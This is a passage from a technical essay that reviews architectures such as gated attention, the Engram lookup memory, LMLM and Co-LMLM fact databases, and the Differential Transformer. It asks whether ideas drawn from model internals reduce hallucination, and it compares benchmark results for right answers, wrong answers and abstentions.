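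The same group next asked how much memory such lookups need. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, prove that a model that reads text in order can answer every lookup only if its memory grows at least in proportion to the text, so a fixed-size summary must eventually lose information. Their design, Based, combines exact attention over a short window of about 64 tokens with approximate attention that keeps a fixed-size summary of everything earlier. They compared it with a transformer and with Mamba, the strongest state-space model at the time, training all three at about 1.3 billion parameters on the same 10 billion tokens.

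| Measure | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting information, SWDE | 42.0 | 30.8 | 25.9 |
| Extracting information, FDA | 73.2 | 24.4 | 12.9 |
| Questions about a passage, SQuAD | 36.2 | 30.5 | 28.2 |
| Tokens written per millisecond | 1.0 | 24.3 | 25.7 |

Based scored an average of 6.2 points higher than Mamba on the three recall tasks. It scored about 22 points lower than the transformer but is faster.

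These tasks resemble the contract example, and a model that is bad at them might well give the wrong notice period. But the scores count correct answers, so they don't measure how often a model invented an answer. This research also explains something transformers do well. Designers learned from it what a more efficient replacement must preserve, which is easier than finding and removing the cause of an error.

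### Attention that has nowhere useful to go

The second precedent began with a memory problem. A chatbot stores data about every earlier token, and in a long conversation this fills up the computer's memory. Developers can save space by keeping only the data for the most recent tokens, but Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that this ruined the output. The perplexity of Llama 2 13B on a long book was 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

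Xiao and colleagues trace this to softmax, which attention heads also use, so the weights in each head must add up to 1. Even a head with nothing relevant to copy has to assign its attention somewhere. Models learn to put this unneeded attention on the first token, which they call an attention sink, because every later position can attend to it. When software deletes the first tokens, that attention shifts to tokens that matter.

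One remedy they discuss adds 1 to the denominator of softmax:

weight_i = e^(x_i) / (1 + Σ e^(x_j))

Suppose a head gives three tokens a low score of −3 each. Ordinary softmax still gives each token a third of the attention. With the extra 1 in the denominator, the three weights add up to only 0.13, so the head copies very little.

In tests on models with 160 million parameters, another remedy worked better. Xiao and colleagues trained a model with the same learned placeholder token at the start of every text. This model needed to keep only that token to reach a perplexity of 18.01 on a long text, whereas the ordinary model had to keep two of its first tokens to reach 18.05. Both the change and the gain are small. Their main method, StreamingLLM, changes only which tokens the software stores, so it isn't a new architecture.

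A few months earlier, *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) had reached a similar diagnosis while studying why a model's activity is hard to store compactly. Some heads learn to do nothing, and to get weights of almost exactly zero they push their scores to extremes. This creates very large numbers elsewhere in the model, which make compact storage difficult. Here too, the internal finding came before the proposed changes, which were a clipped version of softmax and a gate that can switch a head off. Both kept performance about the same or slightly improved it.

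The idea later reached released models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned number in the softmax denominator of every head, which lets the head attend to nothing, and cites the earlier work on sinks. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), MiMo-V2-Flash has the same feature. However, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) hypothesizes that the gpt-oss models still rely on unusually large activity at the first token, because the learned number lets a head discard attention but doesn't let it add a fixed vector of its own.

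### A gate found by trial

The most successful response to attention sinks came out of a broad search. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared over 30 variants of attention in models with 15 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. The best one multiplies the output of each head by a gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the head's output, X is the vector at the current token, W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ gives values between 0 and 1. A head can still attend to an irrelevant token, but a gate near 0 blocks its output. The table shows the scores of four versions of the 15-billion-parameter model on the MMLU knowledge questions.

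| Version | Attention on the first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.8% |
| Gate on each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.8% |
| Gate on the values a head copies | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.2% |
| Output gate that cannot fall below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.1% |

The best gate slowed the model by less than 2%. Larger models without a gate improved much less, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain.

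The gate in the last row left 45.1% of the attention on the first token, yet it delivered almost half of the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement that removing sinks doesn't explain to a second effect. Without a gate, two successive matrices act like a single smaller one, which restricts what the head can compute, and the gate loosens that restriction. The benefit of removing sinks appears mainly in very long texts. On a long-text benchmark at 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated one 79.5. After the researchers extended both models' context to 128,000 tokens, the scores were 58.8 and 31.7. They admit that they have no rigorous explanation for the wider gap.

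By their account, they noticed that a gate inside a more complicated design improved results even without the rest of that design, so they tested gates in every plausible position and only then analysed the one that worked best. But they name *Quantizable Transformers* as the closest earlier work, and it had proposed much the same form of gated attention two years before, based on what attention heads were doing.

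Alibaba Cloud confirms that Alibaba's Qwen team built the gate into Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025. None of this research measured hallucination, and there is no strong reason to expect the gate to affect it much. Transformers had already learned to direct a head's attention to the first token when the head has nothing to copy, which is fairly harmless.

### Engram, a lookup table for phrases

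The third precedent is the closest to hallucination because it concerns facts. In January 2026, researchers from DeepSeek and Peking University introduced a memory module called Engram in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026). They cite the Patchscopes result that a model needs about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales". They argue that this wastes layers, because the meaning of a fixed phrase hardly changes and the model could look it up instead.

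Suppose the model has just read "Princess of Wales", and each word is one token. Engram works as follows:

1. It merges tokens that differ only in form, such as capitalisation. This shrinks the vocabulary by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens ("of Wales") and the last three ("Princess of Wales").
3. For each of these phrases, eight hash functions (fixed formulas that turn a phrase into a row number) pick rows from eight large tables. The rows contain learned numbers, which Engram joins into one memory vector, e.
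4. Two learned matrices turn e into a key k and a value v. The key determines how far the gate opens, and the value is what the module may add to the residual stream.

The gate compares the key with h, the model's current vector at that token:

α = σ( RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(k) / √d )

RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard length, the dot measures how well the two vectors align, and d is the number of entries in each. After a small smoothing operation, the module adds α × v to the residual stream. The better the memory fits the context, the stronger its effect, and it has little effect if the two conflict.

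The gate is quite sensitive to the angle between the two vectors. If we ignore the learned scaling inside RMSNorm, the formula reduces to σ(√d × cos θ), where θ is that angle. The test model had d = 2,560, so √d is about 51. A cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93, and −0.05 gives 0.07. A memory vector at right angles to the context, and so unrelated to it, gives 0.5.

This matters for hallucination because looking up a phrase in the table doesn't show whether the phrase is missing. Every phrase, even the name of a person who doesn't exist, leads to some rows, and other phrases may have shaped those rows. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TF-Engram*, criticise Engram for this mixing. Their version stores a separate entry for each phrase and needs no retraining of the model. It raised the average score of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on ten benchmarks from 57.6 to 59.4. The Karpathy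 error suggested a memory that gives a clear signal when it has no matching record, which Engram doesn't do. Its gate can suppress a poor match, but the gate is trained to improve predictions rather than to detect missing knowledge.

### What Engram gained

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts transformer, which has alternative feed-forward sublayers (experts) like those in Gemma 4 26B and leaves most of its parameters idle at any moment. They kept the total size and the computation per token fixed, and moved some of the idle parameters from experts to memory. Results were best when about 20% to 25% of the idle parameters went to memory. In a model of about 10 billion parameters, the error measure used in training was 1.7248 with no memory and 1.7109 near the best split. Moving most of the idle parameters to memory made results worse again, because a lookup table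 can't replace computation.

They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. One had 72 selectable experts. The other had 55 experts and a memory of 5.7 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Without Engram | With Engram | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (corrected version) | 60.6 | 64.0 | 3.4 |
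| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 3.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 3.4 on MMLU, but its results table shows 3.0 on MMLU and 3.4 on MMLU-Redux. The comparison is well matched and the gains are broad, but the two tests of plain factual recall improved least. That is surprising for a memory module, though it fits the original argument. If Engram mainly saves the model the work of assembling names, it frees layers for reasoning without necessarily adding many facts.

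Other measurements support this explanation. Activity in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled activity in about layer 12 of the other model, as if the lookup had let it skip several layers. The gate opened most on the last words of phrases such as "Alexander the Great". Cheng and colleagues also found that Engram helped the model retrieve several facts hidden in a long text. An earlier version of the Engram model, which was no better than the other model at general prediction, still scored 97.0 on that test, compared with the other model's 84.2.

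In another experiment, they switched the memory off in the finished model. The model kept 81% to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension but only 29% to 44% on factual questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Engram is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. The result may not show this, because if the model relies on the memory to identify names, switching it off would ruin factual recall even if the facts themselves were stored elsewhere. On TriviaQA, the model's score fell to about 15%, which is 29% of its original score, while a 4-billion-parameter model that never had a memory scored 33%. The Engram model had come to depend on its memory, and the researchers acknowledge that it was never trained to run without it.

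All of these benchmarks measure accuracy or prediction. On TriviaQA, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so we can't calculate a hallucination rate from the scores. The models also hadn't been post-trained to abstain.

The internal finding seems to have influenced the purpose and position of the memory more than the basic idea. Tables of short phrases are an old technique, and other teams had recently added them to language models for different reasons. But the finding was published before the design, and Cheng and colleagues tested a prediction that follows from it. If early layers mainly assemble names, the memory should help most near the start. In a smaller model with 12 layers, a single module worked best at layer 2 and helped less in later layers. Layer 1 was slightly worse than layer 2, probably because the gate needs some context before it can evaluate a match.

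### From experiment to released model

DeepSeek has since used Engram in a released model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from September, describes two modules near the positions used in the experiment. Each module has eight tables for each phrase length (two, three and four tokens), and each table has about 16 million rows of 256 numbers. The tables hold 196 billion parameters in total, far more than in the original tests. DeepSeek left out the smoothing operation because the gain did not justify the added complexity.

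The company may have added memory to this model because an earlier report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), found that the Flash version knew much less than the Pro version and attributed the gap to Flash having fewer parameters. A lookup table adds parameters without much extra computation. The software can also work out in advance which rows it will need, so the table can be stored in ordinary computer memory. In the original experiments, a table of 100 billion parameters stored this way slowed the model by at most 2.8%.

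Others have adopted the design too. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) studies Engram layers in both DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model, which keeps the smoothing operation. *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (2026) lists several new tools for storing and serving the tables. Adoption shows that developers find the module worth the resources it takes, but it isn't evidence that these models make fewer false statements.

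### Understanding or trial and error?

A sceptic could accept all three precedents and still doubt that understanding models' insides drives progress. Most changes that developers adopt make models faster or cheaper to run. When processing a million tokens of text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of its predecessor's computation per token and 10% of the memory for earlier tokens, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. Even research on model internals often had these aims. Xiao and colleagues wanted to save memory in long conversations, and the goal of *Quantizable Transformers* was to store a model's activations in fewer bits.

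The gate of Qiu and colleagues is the sceptic's best example. The paper describing it won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the selection committee remarked that such work was possible only with industrial-scale computing. A team with enough computers can try 30 designs and keep the best one without knowing why it works. A good explanation can also mislead designers. H3 passed a test inspired by induction heads, but the test turned out to be too easy.

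Defenders of understanding can reply that a search needs a list of things to try. Research on heads that do nothing had already made gated attention a candidate before Qiu and colleagues ran their search. Understanding also makes the result of a search more useful. Qiu and colleagues showed that the gate works best when each head has its own, when it depends on the current token, and when it can close almost completely. With one gate shared by all heads, 30.1% of the attention stayed on the first token. Designers of other models can use these rules without repeating the search. An average score can also hide a serious weakness, as it did when 6.4% of tokens accounted for most of the gap between attention and its alternatives.

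That last example also supports the sceptic's view, because Arora and colleagues found the weakness by sorting a model's errors, not by looking at its internal activity. The published record is an unreliable guide to which side is right, because researchers seldom publish designs that fail. Nobody knows how many ideas from model internals failed, or how many blind trials did.

Judging by the three cases, understanding a model's insides plays a modest role in designing better architectures. It helped researchers choose what to test, where to put a new component and which abilities a more efficient design had to keep. They then used large training runs to find out whether the idea worked, and sometimes changed it based on the results. None of them found the internal cause of a false statement and removed it by redesigning the model.

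Trial and error can also miss an architecture that hallucinates less if researchers don't test for factual reliability. These teams chose their designs by perplexity and accuracy, neither of which rewards a model for declining to answer when it doesn't know. A few researchers have begun to test candidate architectures directly for factual reliability.

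## Do architectures designed for factual reliability hallucinate less?

Researchers have built several architectures to make language models more factual, and most answer more questions correctly than a comparable transformer. It is less clear whether they also give fewer wrong answers, because most of the tests score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know".

The most thorough attempt is the Limited Memory Language Model (LMLM), which keeps specific facts in a database and looks them up as it writes. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2026). Their 2025 preprint, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, had already described the training and tests.

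### How LMLM moves facts into a database

The sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" relies on common knowledge, such as the fact that people have birth dates, and on specific knowledge, the date itself. Common knowledge is useful in many texts, while the date is useful in few. A model has to memorise the date because it can't work it out from anything else. Kalai and colleagues' theorem about birthdays concerns arbitrary facts of this kind.

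Zhao and colleagues prepared the training text in three steps:

1. GPT-4o marked the facts in a small set of passages and wrote each as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769.
2. A second model removed the facts whose entity or relation was hardest to predict from the preceding text. GPT-4o had seen the whole passage, so some of its queries used information that came later.
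3. A third model, with 8 billion parameters, learned from the remaining examples and marked the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

This produced a database of 54.6 million facts and a version of Wikipedia with a lookup before each marked fact. For example, after "Napoleon was born on", the new text has an opening marker, the query "Napoleon, Birth Date", the value from the database and a closing marker. The original sentence then continues with the date.

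Training minimises the usual prediction error, but leaves some tokens out of the sum:

L = − Σ log p(x_t | x_<t), for every t except returned values and closing markers

x_t is the token at position t and x_<t is all the text before it. Ordinary training penalises a model for failing to predict "August 15, 1769" after "born on", which pushes it to memorise the date. LMLM's training doesn't apply this penalty where the database supplies the date. The penalty does apply when the date appears again in the sentence, but by then the model can copy it from a few tokens earlier. The model therefore learns to write queries and copy the results, and is under little pressure to memorise the facts.

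When the trained model generates text, it writes both the opening marker and the query. Software turns the query into a vector and finds the most similar entry in the database. If the similarity is at least 0.6, the software inserts the stored value and the model continues writing. Otherwise, the software returns the word "unknown".

### More true statements, but not always fewer false ones

Zhao and colleagues trained four LMLMs and four standard models with the same architectures on the same articles. They then tested the models with FactScore and T-REx. In FactScore, a model writes biographies, and a second model splits them into single claims and checks each against a trusted source. The score is the percentage of supported claims, with a penalty for very short texts. In T-REx, the model completes a statement such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", where the right word is "actor".

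| Model | FactScore | T-REx, right answer within the first five words | T-REx, first token right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 | 34.5 |
| LMLM, 382 million parameters | 31.9 | 58.1 | 34.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0 | 60.5 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3 | 67.3 | 60.6 |

In the first two columns, the LMLM comes within about two points of Llama 2 7B, which has 18 times as many parameters. But both tests favor the LMLM, because they cover facts found in Wikipedia, its only training text, and in T-REx the software forced it to look up the missing word. On the stricter T-REx measure, it did no better than the standard model and was ten points behind Llama 2. Llama 2 7B is also a base model, and it sometimes didn't write a biography. When asked about the footballer Ko Itakura, it began a story about a swordsman.

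The comparison with the standard model of the same size is fairer, and there the FactScore more than doubled. Zhao and colleagues also report how many claims an average biography contained. Multiplying that number by the percentage of supported claims, before the penalty for short texts, gives a rough count of true and false claims:

| Architecture and size | Supported claims, standard | Supported claims, LMLM | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, LMLM |
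|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 4.1 | 9.1 | 32.6 | 34.3 |
| Llama 2, 176 million | 2.8 | 10.2 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 5.6 | 10.1 | 33.3 | 30.3 |
| Llama 2, 382 million | 5.4 | 11.0 | 27.0 | 22.7 |

The number of supported claims in the biographies at least roughly doubled in all four pairs. The number of unsupported claims changed much less, rising slightly in the two smaller models and falling by at most 16% in the two larger ones.

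Most of the gain depends on the database. With the database switched off, the 382-million-parameter LMLM scored 12.8 on FactScore and 38.5 on the easier T-REx measure, both below the standard model's scores. It still completed more than a third of the T-REx statements correctly, so either its weights retained some facts or the model could infer them from the wording. The design didn't harm general language ability, since the LMLM averaged 37.8 on five tests of language understanding and the standard model 37.7. The main drawbacks are that the training text has to be marked up and the model has to generate extra tokens for every query.

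### When a lookup fails

The Karpathy error was a reason to build a memory that clearly signals when it has no matching record. LMLM's "unknown" is such a signal, but Zhao and colleagues did not train the model to respond to it. In the biography test, the software inserted the word into the text and the model continued writing. In T-REx, when a lookup failed, the model answered from its weights. So we don't know whether an LMLM would learn to abstain if its training included failed lookups.

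Wrong matches are harder to detect than missing entries. In a sample biography of Itakura, the 382-million-parameter model queried the database for the year he joined his club. The database returned the name of the club, Kawasaki Frontale, and the model wrote "2013". The model then queried the competition in which he made his debut, received "Uruguay", and wrote "2019 Copa América". Each time, the software accepted the answer to a different question, and the model wrote something the database hadn't supplied.

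A model can also combine retrieved facts into a false statement. Both Llama-style LMLMs retrieved 17 June 2019 as the date of Itakura's debut for Japan. The smaller one also retrieved Uruguay as the opponent and wrote that he played against Uruguay that day. The larger one wrote that he played against Chile, so at least one of the two sentences is false. The database stores single facts, so it can't be used to check a sentence that joins two of them.

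Developers can at least trace such errors, because they can read every query and returned value. They can correct or delete a false entry without retraining the model. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the entries about a group of invented authors, the model lost that knowledge and kept its other abilities.

LMLM mainly addresses enrichment errors. Zhao and colleagues relied on evidence that models must see a fact many times to remember it reliably, and that facts are mixed with other abilities in the weights. They didn't start by tracing hallucinations to a faulty component. The design might also prevent errors such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago, because it stores birthplace and workplace as separate relations. But the loose matching that confused a year with a club could also confuse these two relations.

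### Searching with a vector instead of words

LMLM can store only facts that fit the pattern of entity, relation and value, and it has to write out every query. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) removes both restrictions by letting a fact be any short piece of text and using a vector the model has already computed as the query.

To look up a fact, a Co-LMLM writes an opening marker. Software takes the last layer's vector at that marker, finds the most similar vector in the database and inserts the text stored with that match. The last layer's vector reflects everything written so far, so it can contain more context than a query of a few words. Forming a query this way is also faster, taking about 2.2 milliseconds compared with 28.6 for a version of the model that writes a question first.

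The vectors inside a language model aren't naturally suited to searching, so Co-LMLM needs extra training. For each marked fact, a small model writes a question that the fact answers. Let f be the vector at the fact's marker and q the vector for its question. Training then increases

ℓ = log [ exp(f · q / τ) / Σ exp(f · q_k / τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the questions q_k in the current batch of training examples. The value rises when f is close to its own question and far from the others. The constant τ is 0.07, which makes small differences count. If the right question has a similarity of 0.8 and another has 0.5, the right one gets about 73 times the weight. Training applies the same formula from question to fact and combines the result with ordinary word prediction, which again ignores the marked facts.

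Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the facts in 60,000 documents, and smaller models trained on these annotations marked the facts in the rest of Wikipedia and in 90 billion tokens of web text. About 76% of the 790 smaller-model annotations checked were fully correct, and the models missed fewer than 3% of the facts.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions, along with FactScore. The PopQA questions are about obscure subjects, and SimpleQA Verified contains 1,000 difficult factual questions.

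| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 360 million parameters | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 11.9 |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million parameters | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 33.3 |
| The same Co-LMLM without its database | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 16.2 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 45.1 | 24.0 | 2.1 | 17.5 |

The database helps most with obscure subjects. SmolLM2 is almost five times larger than Co-LMLM and learned from more than 100 times as much text, but it did better on only one of these four tests, TriviaQA. Feldman and colleagues also retrained LMLM with an improved set-up. Using only Wikipedia, this version answered 5.6% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, while Co-LMLM answered 21.2%.

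On FactScore, however, two thirds of the claims in Co-LMLM's biographies were still unsupported.

### Is the comparison with GPT-4o mini fair?

Feldman and colleagues point out that Co-LMLM's score of 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified is in line with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and higher than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. This isn't a fair comparison of what the models know, because Co-LMLM had a database of about 240 million facts from Wikipedia. Without the database, it answered only 5 of the 1,000 questions correctly. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, designed the test to measure parametric knowledge, and they found that models with access to tools get nearly everything right. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which presents the original test, GPT-4o mini answered without browsing the web.

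The small size of Co-LMLM is misleading for the same reason. Its weights take up about 0.7 gigabytes, but the search vectors for the Wikipedia database need about 58 gigabytes, even after compression to 240 bytes each, and the stored text needs more space still. Anyone can download the weights from lil-lab's *CoLMLM-360M-FW*, but using the model as intended requires a separate index.

The standard 360-million-parameter model is a better baseline than GPT-4o mini for judging the design, because it learned from the same text. It scored 1.3%. We could also compare complete systems, but then GPT-4o mini should have a search tool too.

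The comparison with Claude is also flawed because it counts only right answers. In the research group Epoch AI's own runs of the test, reported on its page *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 64% of the questions when asked plainly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that a guess is more useful than "I don't know", and the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

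Haas and colleagues report attempts as well as right answers for some older models, which makes it possible to calculate the wrong answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 21.4% | 66.1% |

GPT-4o gave more right answers than Claude Opus 4, but almost four times as many wrong ones. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) found a similar but milder pattern on a different test. OpenAI's o3 answered more questions correctly than GPT-5, but GPT-5 was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted, compared with 58.2% for o3.

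Feldman and colleagues report only the percentage of right answers. If Co-LMLM attempted every question, it got 78% wrong, compared with 21% for Claude Sonnet 4. Its true error rate may be close to 78%, because they did not train it to abstain. If the standard model also attempted every question, it got almost 99% wrong, so the database would have reduced wrong answers by about a fifth. This would be a real improvement, but Co-LMLM would still hallucinate far more than a model that often declines to answer.

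### Wrong retrievals and missing ones

Co-LMLM answered 55 of 100 PopQA questions correctly, and Feldman and colleagues sorted the 45 errors. In 32 of them, the model searched at the right moment but retrieved the wrong text. In 12, it never searched for the fact it needed. In only one, it retrieved the answer but failed to use it.

Some of the wrong retrievals come from ambiguous questions. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the model retrieved Bob Woodward, who wrote a book with that title, but the question was about a novel by Jonathan Kellerman. Others are hallucinations. When asked who directed a film called *The Photo*, the model retrieved the name of a cinematographer and then described *The Photo* as a photographic magazine from Québec. The stored facts may all have been true, but they were about something other than the film. This resembles an extraction error in an ordinary transformer.

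The missed searches seem easier to fix. For the film *Mary's Ankle*, the model looked up the year, the genre and the director, but not the screenwriter it was asked about. When the researchers forced a search before every answer, the model found the right name. Across all 1,399 PopQA questions, forced searches corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct answers wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, forced searches raised the score from 21.7% to 27.6%.

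If no stored vector has a similarity of at least 0.7, Co-LMLM answers from its weights. This is sensible for common knowledge that nobody put in the database. But when a search for a specific fact fails, such as a birth date or a screenwriter, it suggests that the fact is missing, and the designers deliberately kept such facts out of the weights. Neither LMLM nor Co-LMLM treats these two cases differently. A safer version would abstain when a search for a specific fact fails, and use its weights only for questions that don't need one.

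### Memory inside the model

A model can also have a large memory without a readable database. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced a layer that stores millions of learned entries and uses only a few of them for each token. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, developed it further at Meta. They replaced one or more of a transformer's feed-forward sublayers with a memory layer, which works like this:

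I = the positions of the k largest entries in Kq

s = softmax(K_I q)

y = s V_I

The query q comes from the vector at the current token. K is a list of learned keys, V holds a learned value for each key, and y is a weighted average of the k values whose keys fit the query best. The search takes little compute because the layer builds each key from two halves. With about a million entries, it compares the query with two lists of 1,024 half-keys instead of a million full keys.

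Berges and colleagues argue that many of the facts a model needs are simple associations, such as a celebrity's birthday, and that a lookup mechanism stores them more efficiently than the matrices of a feed-forward sublayer. This fits Meng and colleagues' finding that feed-forward sublayers work somewhat like lookup tables. But the argument is about storing facts efficiently and doesn't explain why models make false statements.

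The improved version, Memory+, has three memory layers that share one set of entries. Berges and colleagues compared it with standard models and mixture-of-experts models. Each model was trained on a trillion tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 373 million | 2.6 | 17.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 1.8 billion | 4.0 | 19.9 |
| Memory+ | 1.4 billion | 5.8 | 28.1 |
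| Standard, larger | 720 million | 3.8 | 24.9 |

The Memory+ model in this test is an expanded version of the 373-million-parameter model, and it did better than a standard model twice that size. In another test, the researchers added 128 billion memory parameters to a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The resulting model came close on factual questions to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that took ten times as much computation to train. However, such a memory takes up storage space, and fetching entries from it takes time.

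These scores measure correct answers to short questions. Berges and colleagues left longer texts, where false details can accumulate, to future work. Another reason for caution is that the weights in s always add up to 1, so even a query about a person who doesn't exist retrieves something. Memory+ has a gate that can reduce the result, but the layer has no equivalent of LMLM's "unknown".

Also in 2024, the company Lamini proposed a "mixture of memory experts", in which a model selects from millions of small modules that have memorised particular facts. Lamini showed that such a model can memorise large sets of random numbers, and took this as evidence that ordinary models hallucinate because training stops before they have learned each fact exactly. The experiment shows that the model can store arbitrary facts, but not how it responds when asked about a fact that wasn't in its training data.

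Engram has since returned to the idea of a built-in lookup, but it finds entries using the most recent words instead of a learned query. Feldman and colleagues object that people can't directly read or edit the entries in such memories. If a memory layer returns a wrong birthday, a developer can't simply find the record and correct it.

### Subtracting the noise from attention

A larger memory won't help a model that has the right contract in front of it and copies the wrong notice period. *Differential Transformer* (2024) is more relevant to such errors. The paper shows that transformers often give too much attention to irrelevant parts of a text, which it calls attention noise. Its remedy is to compute two sets of attention weights and subtract one from the other:

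weights = softmax(A₁) − λ softmax(A₂)

A₁ and A₂ are two sets of weights for the same tokens, and λ is a learned number. Suppose the first set gives the right clause a weight of 0.50 and two irrelevant clauses 0.25 each, while the second gives them 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40. If λ is 0.6, subtracting λ times the second set from the first leaves 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01. The right clause now has 95% of the remaining weight instead of 50%. The subtraction removes what the two sets have in common, much as noise-cancelling headphones do with two sound signals.

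The paper reports that the design hallucinates less than an ordinary transformer and is better at finding key information in a text. Here the researchers started from an observation inside the model, that attention is spread too widely, and changed the component where they saw it. But the observation doesn't prove that widely spread attention causes false statements. To test this, they would have to sharpen the attention in an existing model and check whether its errors disappear.

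*NDT* (2026), a later paper on sentiment analysis, also questions this explanation. It proposes that the two sets of weights help because each can specialise in a different aspect of the text, and it combines them without using one to cancel the other. If that is right, the Differential Transformer might work for a different reason from the one that inspired it.

The subtraction also needs much more computation and peak memory in practice, even with the same number of parameters, according to *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025). *Differential Mamba* (2025) applied the idea to Mamba, a state-space design, so it isn't limited to transformers.

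### A token for "I don't know"

In *I Don't Know* (2024), Cohen and colleagues added an "I don't know" token to a model's vocabulary so that the model could decline to predict the next word. They then continued training on ordinary text with a modified objective that encourages the model to move some of its probability to the new token when it is uncertain about the next word.

Suppose a model would complete "Paris is the capital of" with "Germany". If enough probability moves to the new token, the model produces that token and abstains instead of giving the wrong answer. The method doesn't need a set of questions or labels showing what the model knows, because the model's predictions can be checked against the training text. Of the designs in this group, this method targets wrong answers most directly. It adds no knowledge, so it can't be expected to produce more right answers, and it may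 produce fewer if the model becomes too cautious.

The new token is likely to fail in two cases. If the training text often repeats a popular myth, the model predicts the myth confidently and the prediction matches the text, so the new token gets no probability. The model may also be uncertain for reasons unrelated to facts. After "The weather that day was", many words would be acceptable, and "I don't know" isn't the right response.

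Adding the new token mainly changes the training objective and barely changes the architecture, since the layers, attention and memory stay the same. Post-training also teaches assistants to abstain, which serves the same purpose without a special token.

### Beyond small models

LMLM and Co-LMLM have fewer than 400 million parameters, so we don't know how they would behave at the scale of leading models. A larger model might write better queries and detect when a retrieved fact doesn't fit. But it stores more facts in its weights, so the database would add less. SmolLM2's lead on TriviaQA suggests ordinary training already works fairly well for common facts.

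Researchers have tested built-in memories at larger sizes. Berges and colleagues added 64 billion memory parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model. After a trillion tokens of training, it approached the performance of Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion. DeepSeek has released a larger model with Engram, but the release doesn't show whether the memory reduces hallucination. Some leading closed models may already use similar components, but their full designs are secret.

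Marking up enough text would be a large but manageable task. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on more than 160 times as much text as Feldman and colleagues marked up from the web, but their small annotation models were built to process large amounts of text efficiently. Post-training is a less obvious obstacle. Co-LMLM's database uses vectors that the model produced, and further training changes the vectors it produces, so new queries may no longer match old entries. Feldman and colleagues list this as an open problem. It matters for hallucination because a Co-LMLM would need post-training to learn to say "I don't know" when a search fails.

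## Can the same knowledge reduce hallucination without a new architecture?

Most of the designs tested so far require developers to train a model from scratch. But developers can also apply what they know about a model's internals to an existing transformer, as Nguyen and colleagues did with the policy they trained on the Commit-Abstain Circuit. Developers can change the model's activity while it runs, or use its internal signals to train it further. Both approaches take far fewer resources than a new architecture, but they compete with methods that don't use the model's internals, such as web search.

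### Suppressing features while the model runs

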